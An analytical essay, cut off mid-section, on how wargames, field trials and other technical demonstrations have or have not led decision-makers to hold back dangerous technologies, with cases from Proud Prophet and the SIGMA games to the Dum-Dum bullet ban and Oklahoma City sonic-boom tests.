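# When technical demonstrations have persuaded decision-makers not to deploy a dangerous capability

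## How to tell whether a demonstration changed a decision

A technical demonstration is a wargame, test, staged attack, calculation or briefing meant to show decision-makers what a technology does or would do. Armies and companies mostly stage demonstrations to win approval for something new. Experts have also used them to persuade decision-makers that technologies ranging from the hydrogen bomb to electronic voting were too dangerous to use, or to use yet.

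Deployment means putting a capability into service, whether by fielding a weapon, launching a system or releasing an AI model. The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to deploy it or hold it back. Restraint is a decision to cancel, withdraw, restrict, modify or delay a deployment. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Matthijs Maas, for example, reserves it for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). The wider meaning covers both a six-week delay and a permanent cancellation, so readers also need to know how long the restraint lasted.

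A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Officials and companies have only a few years' experience of acting on the results, so people look to older technologies for guidance. However, in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found none of them a perfect analogue.

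### Four steps from evidence to result

A demonstration produces lasting restraint only if the decision-maker sees the evidence, believes it and acts on it, and the decision then stands. Each step can fail. A deputy can fail to pass on the report. An official can watch a test and conclude that the conditions were artificial. Another can accept the result and deploy anyway because a rival is about to. A successor can reverse the decision two years later. Even if each step had a 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 24% of the time.

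People who study how governments use research have long used ladders of this kind. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities what had happened to their work over the previous five years. Their ladder had six rungs: the researcher sends the results to practitioners, who read them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a choice, and apply them. About 33% of the scholars reached the top rung. The biggest loss came at the first rung, where 29% said they never or only rarely sent their results to practitioners. Of the 800 whose work practitioners had read, 170 got no further because nobody cited it.

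Users' receptiveness (whether they found the research relevant, credible and well timed) predicted scholars' success on each of the first five rungs, while designing a project around users' needs did not predict success on any of them. The true success rates are probably lower than reported, because the scholars judged their own influence and could pass a rung by answering "sometimes". The ladder also doesn't measure whether a decision lasted.

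### A decision model with numbers

The second and third steps, believing and acting, are easy to confuse, and a simple example with invented numbers helps to separate them. Suppose an official will deploy a capability unless the chance of unacceptable harm exceeds 10%. Experts run a test and get an alarming result, which is three times as likely if the capability is dangerous as if it is safe.

Bayes' rule gives the official's new belief. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

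odds after the result = odds before the result × 3

An official who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. The test result triples the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. That is over the limit, so the official stops deployment. A colleague who sees the same test, trusts it equally and also reasons correctly, but starts at 1%, will deploy, because odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, or about 3%.

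| Belief before | Belief after | Decision without the test | Decision with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Deploy | Deploy |
| 5% | 14% | Deploy | Hold back |
| 12% | 29% | Hold back | Hold back |

The official in the bottom row, who already put the danger at 12%, would have held back anyway. The test made that official much more worried but did not change the decision. Evidence of this strength changes the decision only for people who start between about 3.6% and 10%. To change the decision of the official who starts at 1%, the experts would need a result more than eleven times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

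The 10% limit also depends on how the official weighs the harm against the benefit. Suppose that deployment brings a benefit B for certain and a harm H with probability p. Deploying is worthwhile as long as p is less than B/H, so a 10% limit implies that the official thinks the harm is ten times as large as the benefit. An official who values the benefit twice as highly has a limit of 20% and would still deploy at 14%. Regulators often have a lower limit because they take the blame when something they approved goes badly and get little credit when it goes well, an asymmetry Rick Korzekwa points out in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of three case studies.

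A demonstration is weaker evidence to an official who distrusts the experts behind it, and any expert whom officials already regard as a campaigner faces this problem. Suppose an alarming result had a 60% chance of appearing if the capability is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe, a ratio of 3. If the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the experts would have produced an alarming result whatever the truth, the two chances become 80% and 60%, and the ratio drops to 1.33. An official who started out believing there was a 5% chance that the capability is dangerous ends up at under 7% and deploys.

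A test that experts propose to discourage deployment can also lead to it, because the test may find no danger. Suppose again that the test shows danger 60% of the time if the capability is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is not. A result showing no danger is then half as likely if the capability is dangerous (40%) as if it is safe (80%). An official who was holding back because they saw a 15% chance of danger would lower that estimate to about 8% and deploy.

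### Judging what difference it made

A demonstration's counterfactual influence is the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided without it. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) defines the influence of a protest similarly, as the probability of the outcome given the protest minus its probability without the protest. The second probability is harder to estimate because nobody observed what would have happened without the protest.

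Historians nevertheless have rules for reasoning about what would have happened without a demonstration. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, recommends changing as little of the real past as possible. For a demonstration, this means imagining that bad weather had postponed the test or that the briefer had fallen ill, with the same officials, budgets and enemies in place. It also helps to stick to alternatives that people considered at the time. The claim that officials would have deployed the capability is easier to support if they had a signed deployment order on the desk than if deployment was a distant proposal that three agencies disliked. Levy also warns about hindsight, which makes whatever happened look more inevitable than it was, and about "counterfactuals of convenience", which writers pick because they support a favoured account. Accounts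 by people who believe in wargames or safety testing run that risk.

Political scientists weigh the evidence within a single case using process tracing, the close study of the steps that led to an outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts its tests by what passing or failing them proves. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a "smoking gun" test confirms a hypothesis, but failing does not eliminate it. A "straw in the wind" test only makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely, while a "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators.

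Timing is a hoop test, because a demonstration cannot have caused a decision that came before it. Harrison examined whether protest contributed to the cancellation of two geoengineering experiments, SCoPEx and SPICE. SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study the spraying of reflective particles into the stratosphere. Its advisory committee put a trial flight in Sweden on hold about a month after the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups published a letter demanding cancellation. Largely because of that sequence, Harrison estimates that public pressure raised the probability of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. The organisers of SPICE, an earlier project of the same sort, announced a postponement hours before campaigners published their open letter. The letter cannot have caused the postponement, although the organisers may have seen opposition coming. Harrison estimates that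 public pressure raised the probability of SPICE's eventual cancellation by only 10 to 30 points.

Records of deliberation are the most likely place to find conclusive evidence that a demonstration changed a decision. The best evidence would be minutes from before the test in which officials plan to deploy, and minutes from after it in which they change their minds and give the result as their reason. Few cases have both. Governments classify such papers for decades, and the decisive conversation may never have been recorded.

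The remaining evidence is what participants said afterwards, which Blatter calls "confessions" in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*. Participants know things that no document records, but they also forget, and they like to think they mattered. For example, the claim that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, changed nuclear strategy rests heavily on participants' memories. Officials also have an incentive to cite a demonstration as the reason for a choice they had already made on other grounds. Scholars who study how research is used call this symbolic use. Landry and colleagues distinguish it from instrumental use, in which a single study leads to a decision that nobody would have made otherwise. Only in instrumental use does the demonstration change the decision, but the written record can look the same in both cases.

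A government may drop a weapon for reasons other than a demonstration, such as high costs, generals who never wanted it, an approaching election, or a recent accident that frightened people. The US Senate ended funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, in 1971 after more than thirty groups had lobbied against it, but Harrison thinks technical problems and rising costs may have counted for more. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s. The bomb seemed likely to provide little deterrence, competed with the welfare state for money, and threatened to split the governing party. Harrison therefore gives protest at most 15 points in the Swedish case, and perhaps as few as one.

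A 2019 addendum to Collier stresses, though, that two rival explanations can both be true and can work together. A test might show that a weapon is unsafe, and the price of making it safe might then lead officials to cancel the programme. "Cost" would then be a correct entry in the budget history, but the demonstration would still have changed the outcome.

### The cases nobody hears about

Even if we judged every known case correctly, the known cases would be a biased sample. When a briefing stops a weapon, the briefer has good reason to keep telling the story. When the programme goes ahead anyway, the briefing is usually forgotten unless a disaster follows and somebody finds the warning. The known failures are therefore disproportionately ones where the experts were right. Secret programmes may leave no public record whichever way the decision went.

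If successful demonstrations become public more often than failed ones, the public record can greatly overstate how often demonstrations work. Suppose experts stage 100 demonstrations and ten of them stop a deployment. If eight of the ten successes but only nine of the ninety failures become public, a historian will find seventeen cases and calculate a success rate of 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

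Restraint itself, by contrast, is probably undercounted. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people underestimate how often it has happened because they remember new weapons and broken treaties better than machines that were never built. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology never worked. Historians may miss many cases of restraint and still give demonstrations too much credit for the ones they know.

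### What earlier collections found

The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers only cases where the reason was concern about harm that would not fall directly on the decision-maker, such as an ethical objection or a risk to distant people. The group investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases that nobody on the project had investigated, including airships and fracking.

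Korzekwa mainly concluded from the three cases that social norms, especially when backed by enforceable rules, can hold back technologies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Scientists had unusual influence early on. Research on geoengineering was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the silence, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Past disasters also seemed to matter, and opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. But Korzekwa could not tell whether such events had caused the opposition or only given existing opponents a good example, and the same uncertainty applies to demonstrations. A deeper weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who could have profited from these technologies, so people may have resisted much less temptation than the totals suggest. Restraint can also be unwise, and Korzekwa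 considers public support for the present nuclear safety regime a grave mistake.

Harrison's collection takes its subtitle, "Have We Ever Said No?", from a question in a book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who doubted that societies can refuse a powerful technology for long. It covers geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops. Harrison found that protest had some influence in all six areas. The highest estimate of that influence is 40 to 70 points, for particular emissions cuts in Britain's climate policy in 2019. The estimate for Europe's halt on new modified crops in the late 1990s, which no disaster had prompted, is 30 to 50 points. Harrison discloses having taken part in AI protests and basing all these figures on two to four hours of research per case. Harrison also picked cases where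 restraint and protest occurred together, so the collection can't show how often protest fails.

Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need analysis. The list mixes cases where governments feared the risks with cases where they ran out of money or were preoccupied with disputes between their own agencies. None of the three collections was designed to isolate the effect of a test or a briefing on the person who made the decision.

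## Wargames played by or for national leaders

A wargame is an exercise in which people play the sides in a conflict and face the results of their choices. Decision-makers can take part in a wargame, whereas most demonstrations only present them with evidence, which they may ignore. In June 1983, the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, secretly took part in a game code-named Proud Prophet, which ended in general nuclear war. According to people who worked on the game, the two men then discarded several of their government's ideas about how to fight a nuclear war.

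### How Proud Prophet escalated

The idea came from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run wargames at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (War Room, 2026), by former Defense Department executive Frank Jones, reconstructs what happened. Schelling had wanted to stage a superpower crisis game during the Kennedy presidency, but Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling met Vessey's predecessor and Weinberger to propose a game that would test the existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis.

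Weinberger agreed to play but wanted to hide it. He thought the other players would behave differently if they knew, and that a leak could alarm the Soviet Union at an already tense time. So Phillip Karber, who ran a new strategy centre that reported directly to Weinberger and the chairman, Vessey, stood in for Weinberger. Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for Vessey. Weinberger and Vessey still made the final decisions.

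Preparation took a year and a half and included a test run and a separate game about mobilising industry. The fighting phase began on 13 June and took up twelve days of round-the-clock play over seven weeks. Several hundred people from all the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part. Schelling led the control team, which managed the scenario and judged the result of each move. The blue team followed NATO's actual strategy of direct defence, then deliberate escalation, then "general nuclear response", and used a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war. The red team, made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

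The war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible, and then took up defensive positions along the border. When the Soviets and their Warsaw Pact allies attacked, NATO's line held, though only just in the north. The Soviets hit NATO's air bases with chemical weapons so that fewer aircraft could attack their tanks. Pact troops then started to break through, and Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviets replied in kind, aiming to stop reinforcements from reaching the front.

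At that point the front stabilised, but both sides began using larger nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Western and Central Europe and did especially heavy damage in Poland. Each side used a hotline to explain what it was doing, and neither believed the other. They then fired strategic weapons at military targets, including a Soviet naval base on the Baltic, and also damaged cities. The war spread to Hawaii, Alaska and America's allies in Asia. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, while the continental United States and nearly all of the European Soviet Union were still intact. NATO had been through the first two stages of its strategy, and Weinberger ordered the third. By the end of the game, half a billion people had died in it.

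The leaders on both sides had wanted to avoid nuclear war, but carrying out their existing plans led them into one. American planners had assumed that the Soviets would respond to a limited nuclear strike by accepting a ceasefire. According to Karber, the team playing the Soviets instead retaliated massively.

### What changed after the game

The strongest claim about Proud Prophet's influence comes from Paul Bracken, a political scientist who served as the game's chronicler. In *The Second Nuclear Age*, he writes that Weinberger and Vessey judged many strategic concepts irresponsible or out of line with what American forces could do, and that these were "immediately thrown out". These concepts included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land.

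The Defense Department has declassified the after-action report but blacked out much of it, including the findings and their implications for real policy. The claim therefore rests mainly on accounts by Bracken and Karber, who both worked on the game.

The game could have changed an existing policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* recounts that in March 1982 Weinberger signed a classified guidance document that embraced "protracted nuclear war". In May, President Reagan ordered the development of forces that could sustain such a conflict. Weinberger also gave the orders in the game, fifteen months after signing the guidance. No public document from after the game shows him reversing the guidance and giving the result as his reason.

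Taken literally, the claim that the game ended talk of limited nuclear war and launch on warning is wrong, because much of US and NATO nuclear policy stayed the same. In November 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within minutes of Soviet territory. NATO kept its three-stage strategy until 1991. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), the Pentagon was adopting plans for limited nuclear strikes in the late 1970s and the 1980s. The United States has also kept the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning.

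The Pershing deployment is weaker evidence against the game's influence than it looks. NATO governments had agreed to it in 1979 and spent years defending it against mass protests. Weinberger could have become much more afraid of nuclear war without wanting to reopen that agreement. NATO also rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons that November, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. After-action reports published by the National Security Archive show that NATO's supreme commander had decided beforehand to reduce the level of the simulated nuclear exchange. Proud Prophet might have been one reason for that decision, but he could have had many others.

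A bigger problem for the claim is that exercises had begun to move away from nuclear weapons before 1983, so a game that year can't have started the shift, though it may have strengthened it. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the Soviet General Staff, said that by 1981 the Soviets had seen NATO become much more cautious about nuclear weapons in its exercises (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a set of interviews for the Pentagon). *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* (Blackwell, 2020), a study of more than 200 nuclear exercises on land, likewise finds that by 1982 the large exercises on both sides showed almost only conventional fighting.

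An official could also accept the outcome of Proud Prophet and still want plans for limited strikes. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in the 1970s, argued that such plans would deter the Soviets because the Soviets did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited. If he was right, evidence that limited strikes lead to general war is a reason never to carry out the plans, but it also makes them a better deterrent, so it is not a reason to abandon them.

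Bracken has elsewhere described the main lesson more modestly, saying Weinberger learned that the United States was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis". This fits the evidence better. The game probably shook Weinberger's confidence in plans he had recently endorsed and may have changed what he would have advised in a real crisis, but there is little sign that it kept any weapon from being deployed.

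### An exercise that frightened Brezhnev

In 1992 Danilevich told Hines and colleagues about three exercises that the Soviet General Staff ran in the early 1970s on the consequences of an American first strike. The participants in the last one, in 1972, included Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, prime minister Alexei Kosygin and defence minister Andrei Grechko. Officers presented computer models in which the United States fired 70% of its strategic arsenal. In the models, the strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens, destroyed 85% of the country's industry and left the armed forces with a thousandth of their former strength. Radiation across the European part of the country reached several times a lethal dose.

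Danilevich said Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified" during the exercise, which included three launches of real missiles with dummy warheads. When Brezhnev had to press the button, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times for reassurance: "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?"

The demonstration had a very strong effect on the person who saw it, but the General Staff suppressed the results. Danilevich's summary of the study went unpublished because his superiors thought it would damage morale. In later studies, the analysts added coefficients to their models that lowered the predicted destruction. In these models, some warheads failed to explode or missed their targets, and fewer burst at ground level, where they create the most fallout. The changes made nuclear war look more bearable, and Danilevich thought they made Soviet leaders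 somewhat more willing to fight one until the early or mid-1980s.

Danilevich also said that after 1972 the planners maximised the share of weapons they would use in a first strike, on the theory that whoever struck first would win. Burr and Savranskaya read the wider set of interviews as showing that pre-emption (striking an enemy who is about to launch) remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, but was never official doctrine. On either account, the frightening model did not make the planners more cautious during the 1970s.

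Brezhnev's fear may even have reduced his influence. In an earlier interview, in 1990, Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and so left them to the defence minister, who was free to decide what forces the country needed. A serious build-up resumed in 1975–76, and the people who ordered it did not consider what would happen if anyone used the weapons.

The General Staff had more success with Fidel Castro. In the early 1980s he pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. Soviet officers explained what the fallout from such strikes would do to Cuba, and Danilevich said this changed Castro's position considerably. Castro had no authority over Soviet missiles, so the briefing stopped a demand rather than a deployment. It also concerned damage to his own island that he had apparently not considered, and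 he didn't have to give up any weapons of his own.

All of this depends on the memory of one retired general, Danilevich, who was recalling the 1972 exercise twenty years later. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Hines and colleagues acknowledged that time distorts memories and people recall selectively, but defended such interviews because archives rarely show why somebody made a decision. The account is at least not self-serving, since Danilevich was describing how his own work came to nothing.

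### Warnings that governments set aside

NATO's Carte Blanche exercise of June 1955 frightened the public. Aircraft simulated hundreds of nuclear strikes, most of them on West German soil, and histories usually give the estimated toll as 1.7 million Germans killed. West Germany was debating rearmament, and the opposition used the figure against Konrad Adenauer's government. Neither Adenauer nor NATO changed course, and in 1957 voters gave Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally an absolute majority. The US Army later fielded two small nuclear weapons developed especially for use in Europe, a demolition charge and the Davy Crockett recoilless rifle. Blackwell reports that the Army's exercises showed both to be almost useless, but that the Soviets, watching from outside, became convinced they were highly effective.

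The Pentagon ran the SIGMA games from 1962 to 1967 to explore what would happen if the United States fought in Vietnam. Players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, and the head of the Air Force, General Curtis LeMay. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes how the blue team, which played the United States, tried and failed in game after game to bomb North Vietnam into submission. After the first game, in 1962, the red team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while blue had seemed to be trying only not to lose.

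SIGMA II-64 was played in September 1964, while President Johnson's advisers were considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why they were contemplating an air campaign when a recent wargame had demonstrated "the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". A few weeks later another senior official, William Bundy, circulated a 42-page paper that set out five options, including systematic military pressure on the North. The paper was not an attempt to answer all of Ball's arguments, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Sustained bombing began in early 1965.

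The warning failed at more than one step. Ball and the CIA's director, John McCone, both recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing, but other senior officials, including McGeorge Bundy, criticised the games. LeMay complained that they gave too little weight to airpower. McNamara, who was still defence secretary, thought they put too much emphasis on human emotions and too little on rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results ever got past McNamara to Johnson.

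Johnson might have gone ahead even if he had seen them. The historian Mark Moyar argued at a 2024 event that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought abandoning South Vietnam would be far worse, because other Asian countries would then fall to communism (Hoover Institution, 2024).

Officials also had warnings from outside the games. In its 1971 summary of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the New York Times reported that the bombing began despite a contrary judgement within the government. Researchers at RAND interviewed nearly 150 captured or defecting Viet Cong fighters and found them highly motivated. When the researchers briefed John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, he replied that if they were right, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war". Officials may have found wargames easy to dismiss as a method, but they also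 dismissed the interviews.

### What senior players did with nuclear weapons

Looking at single famous games invites the selection problem that affects the whole subject. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) instead uses declassified records from 26 American political-military games between 1958 and 1972. The players included senior officials and officers, and the opponents included both nuclear and non-nuclear states. Pauly wanted to know why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and the games provided a record of senior people explaining their choices afterwards, which real crises seldom do.

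The players were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, sets out how often each reason came up:

| Reason players gave | Games in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Deterrence (fear of retaliation) | 12 |
| Practicality (no military need) | 9 |
| Reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Precedent | 1 |

Pauly concludes that players avoided using nuclear weapons mainly because they feared retaliation, thought conventional weapons would work better, or worried about their country's reputation. Moral objections were rare. The practical argument also appears in a 1967 study of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The senior players were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, which is a reason to doubt demonstrations that use students instead of officials.

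Ludvik agrees that the games give little support to the idea of a moral taboo, but considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In one 1972 game, for example, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited conflict and also worried about escalation, yet Pauly counted only deterrence. It may also be unsurprising that players didn't use nuclear weapons in some scenarios. Pauly's online appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not fight, nobody would have expected the players to use nuclear weapons.

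Pauly's players were more cautious than those in Proud Prophet, where Defence Secretary Weinberger himself ordered a massive nuclear attack. The most likely explanation is that the games had different purposes. Proud Prophet was meant to test existing war plans, so the blue team followed them through each stage, against an enemy that was overrunning NATO's defences. The players in Pauly's sample were mostly working out what policy to adopt. Proud Prophet is therefore better evidence about what the war plans would lead to than about whether Weinberger would have followed them in a real war.

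### What a wargame can and cannot show

Wargames are good at revealing how opposing plans interact. A staff can check its own war plan for years without noticing that its second stage triggers the enemy's third, because that becomes visible only when somebody plays the enemy and responds. One game is enough to show that such a path exists. Proud Prophet showed that NATO's strategy could lead from a few artillery shells to general war, which was worth knowing however likely that outcome was.

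Wargames can also show people misreading each other. Proud Prophet's organisers wrote in their after-action report that signals one side thinks are clear are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". Both teams in that game were largely American, spoke the same language and had a working hotline, so real adversaries would probably misread each other more. Blackwell found that the two superpowers watched each other's nuclear exercises for decades and misjudged capabilities and intentions. Soviet planners became convinced that a European war would quickly turn nuclear partly because they had seen this happen in NATO's exercises.

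The red team's play in Proud Prophet, however, shows only what Americans thought the Soviets would do. Later testimony supports their view fairly well. Danilevich said that for most of the 1970s Soviet policy was to answer any nuclear use with a full strategic strike. But he also said that the General Staff began to consider limited nuclear war from about 1979, and that by 1980–81 it seriously expected that a whole war might stay conventional. A red team with access to those discussions might have played differently.

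A wargame cannot establish the probability of an outcome. Organisers rarely repeat a seminar-style game with exactly the same scenario, so there is usually only one result from which to estimate a frequency. Jones argues in War Room that Proud Prophet's ending was not an aberration, because games in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly. But if the three games were independent and were not chosen for their endings, all three would end in catastrophe about 5% of the time even if only 37% of such games did (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Three out of three is therefore compatible with a wide range of true rates. Those rates also describe games, whose players know that nobody will die, rather than real crises.

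The accuracy of the SIGMA games makes it tempting to ignore this limit. Their players anticipated when the United States would begin bombing and when it would land Marines at Da Nang, and concluded that the war might need 500,000 troops, as it did by the end of 1967. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies how games affect foreign policy, warned at the Hoover event against judging a game by whether it predicted the future correctly. She thinks its main value is exposing the reasoning and beliefs behind people's decisions. By that standard, the SIGMA games would have been just as useful if North Vietnam had given in.

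Players can still treat a game seriously enough to learn from it. During the Cuban missile crisis McNaughton, who had played in Schelling's games a few months earlier, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik points out that people may still behave differently when their choices have no real consequences. Danilevich said of his own calculations that analysts could work out the damage from a given strike, but in a real war "you might not find the man who will press that button".

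Designers can also steer the outcome, deliberately or not, because they choose how the crisis starts, who plays, what counts as success and when to stop. In Proud Prophet the designers opened with a biological attack on a capital city, which left little room for a quiet settlement. Schelling, who oversaw the judging of each move, had been writing about how limited wars get out of control for more than twenty years. There is no evidence that he biased the game, but a sceptical general could reasonably have asked whether he had. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how two groups at RAND designed games about nuclear weapons in the 1950s and got opposite results, with the mathematicians quick to launch and the social scientists holding back.

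Some exercises leave the players hardly any choice. Blackwell notes that Soviet exercises were mostly scripted drills in which NATO always decided to use nuclear weapons first, and the Soviet side almost always struck before NATO could. Organisers can also overrule an unwelcome result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, the red team sank much of the US fleet in the opening attack, and the organisers refloated the ships and restricted the red team's later moves. They had some excuse, since thousands of troops were waiting to train, but the rest of the exercise was poor evidence about whether the fleet could survive.

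A wargame's result is more convincing when it contradicts what the designers set out to show. Ludvik quotes the record of the wargame DETEX, whose designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and as safe to use as possible. The American players still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. A catastrophe in a scenario built to produce one should barely change anyone's mind. Officials who want to use a wargame as evidence should therefore ask to see the scenario and the umpires' rulings as well as the outcome.

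Researchers can now get around the problem of small numbers by having language models play the same crisis as often as they like. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that simulated nuclear crises using language models have already produced alarming headlines. But repeated runs measure only how often one model escalates in one scenario. Since undergraduates turned out to be a poor substitute for senior officials, researchers would need to show that a model is a better one.

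## Field trials that measured harm to people

A field trial is a physical test of a technology under conditions meant to resemble its use. It can measure real harm on a small scale, whereas the half-billion deaths in Proud Prophet were imaginary. Governments had to respond to measurements from field trials when they debated expanding bullets in 1899, supersonic airliners in the 1960s and cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. Each time, much of the argument was about whether the trial resembled real use.

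### Bruns and the Dum-Dum bullet

In the 1890s British soldiers on India's north-western frontier complained that their new rifle bullet, narrow and jacketed in hard metal, went straight through attackers without stopping them. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, then made a bullet with an exposed lead tip, which flattened on impact and tore a wider wound. In 1898 Paul von Bruns, professor of surgery at Tübingen in Germany, published experiments showing that soft-nosed bullets caused terrible wounds at short range. Critics of the British bullet cited his work, and it came up when 26 governments met at The Hague in 1899 to discuss limits on warfare.

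Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, replied that Bruns had tested a different bullet. The Tübingen bullets had a long stretch of exposed lead, while the Dum-Dum's jacket stopped just short of the tip. This was a serious objection because a bullet with more exposed lead flattens more. Ardagh also argued that Britain needed the Dum-Dum in colonial wars against people he called savages, who kept charging after an ordinary bullet hit them.

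In July 1899 John Dillon, an Irish MP, pressed the government about another British bullet, which he suspected of expanding like the Dum-Dum. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the War Office minister George Wyndham refused to release Britain's own test results, saying they contained confidential information, but added that the experimenters had not ignored the humanitarian side. Britain was therefore asking other governments to reject Bruns's evidence without giving them better evidence.

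The conference voted 22 to 2 for a ban, with Britain and the United States against. William Conant Church, editor of the American *Army and Navy Journal*, called the delegates hypocrites. In an editorial reprinted in Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013), he cited an English writer who thought Russia's newest rifle bullet made a worse wound than the Dum-Dum, a claim that only a trial of both bullets under the same conditions could have settled.

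Bruns's experiments probably made little difference to the vote. Most armies had already switched to fully jacketed bullets, because the new smokeless powder put more force on a bullet than soft lead could withstand. Finabel (2026), a European military research body, argues that a ban became possible only after this switch. An earlier proposal had failed because replacing soft lead bullets would have cost too much. By 1899 most delegates could vote for a ban without giving anything up, and Britain, which most wanted expanding bullets, was not persuaded. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) gives more weight to the delegates' growing concern about the horrors of new weapons. The experiments may have added to that concern, but there was little resistance to a ban outside Britain.

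Britain nevertheless began to hold back from using expanding bullets before it accepted the ban. In October 1899, two weeks into the Boer War, Wyndham told Parliament that British troops in South Africa had used no hollow-pointed bullets and offered to show Dillon a fully covered bullet (Hansard). The ban did not apply to that war because it covered only wars between countries that had accepted it. Britain may have feared the diplomatic consequences of using expanding bullets, but its newer ones also sometimes shed their jackets inside the rifle. Britain formally joined the ban in 1907.

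The ban has lasted, although armies have found ways to get similar wounds from legal bullets. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* gives as examples bullets whose hard jacket does not entirely cover the core or has cuts in it. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had wanted to ban any bullet that wounded more cruelly than necessary to put a soldier out of action. Applying his rule would have required wound tests, while anyone can identify the declaration's examples by inspecting the jacket. But in 1910 Britain adopted a fully jacketed bullet with a light filling in its tip, which made it tumble in the body and cause a larger wound. According to 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015), new designs had made it very subjective by the First World War which bullets were illegal, and each side accused the other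 of using illegal ones. Coupland and Loye (2003) report in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* that states have widely adhered to the ban and that it has become customary law, which binds even states that never signed.

### Sonic booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration) set out to test whether the public would tolerate these booms every day. The agency had a stake in the answer because it also ran the government's programme to build a supersonic airliner. According to Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*, the New York Times reported before the test that the agency was convinced the booms would not be prohibitive.

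The FAA chose Oklahoma City, where it and the Air Force were the largest employers and the Chamber of Commerce welcomed the test. From February to July, Air Force jets produced 1,253 booms over the city. NASA collected measurements from about 1,225 of the flights and lists these measurements in *Summary of Sonic Boom Rise Times Observed During FAA Community Response Studies*. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times each. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports the results.

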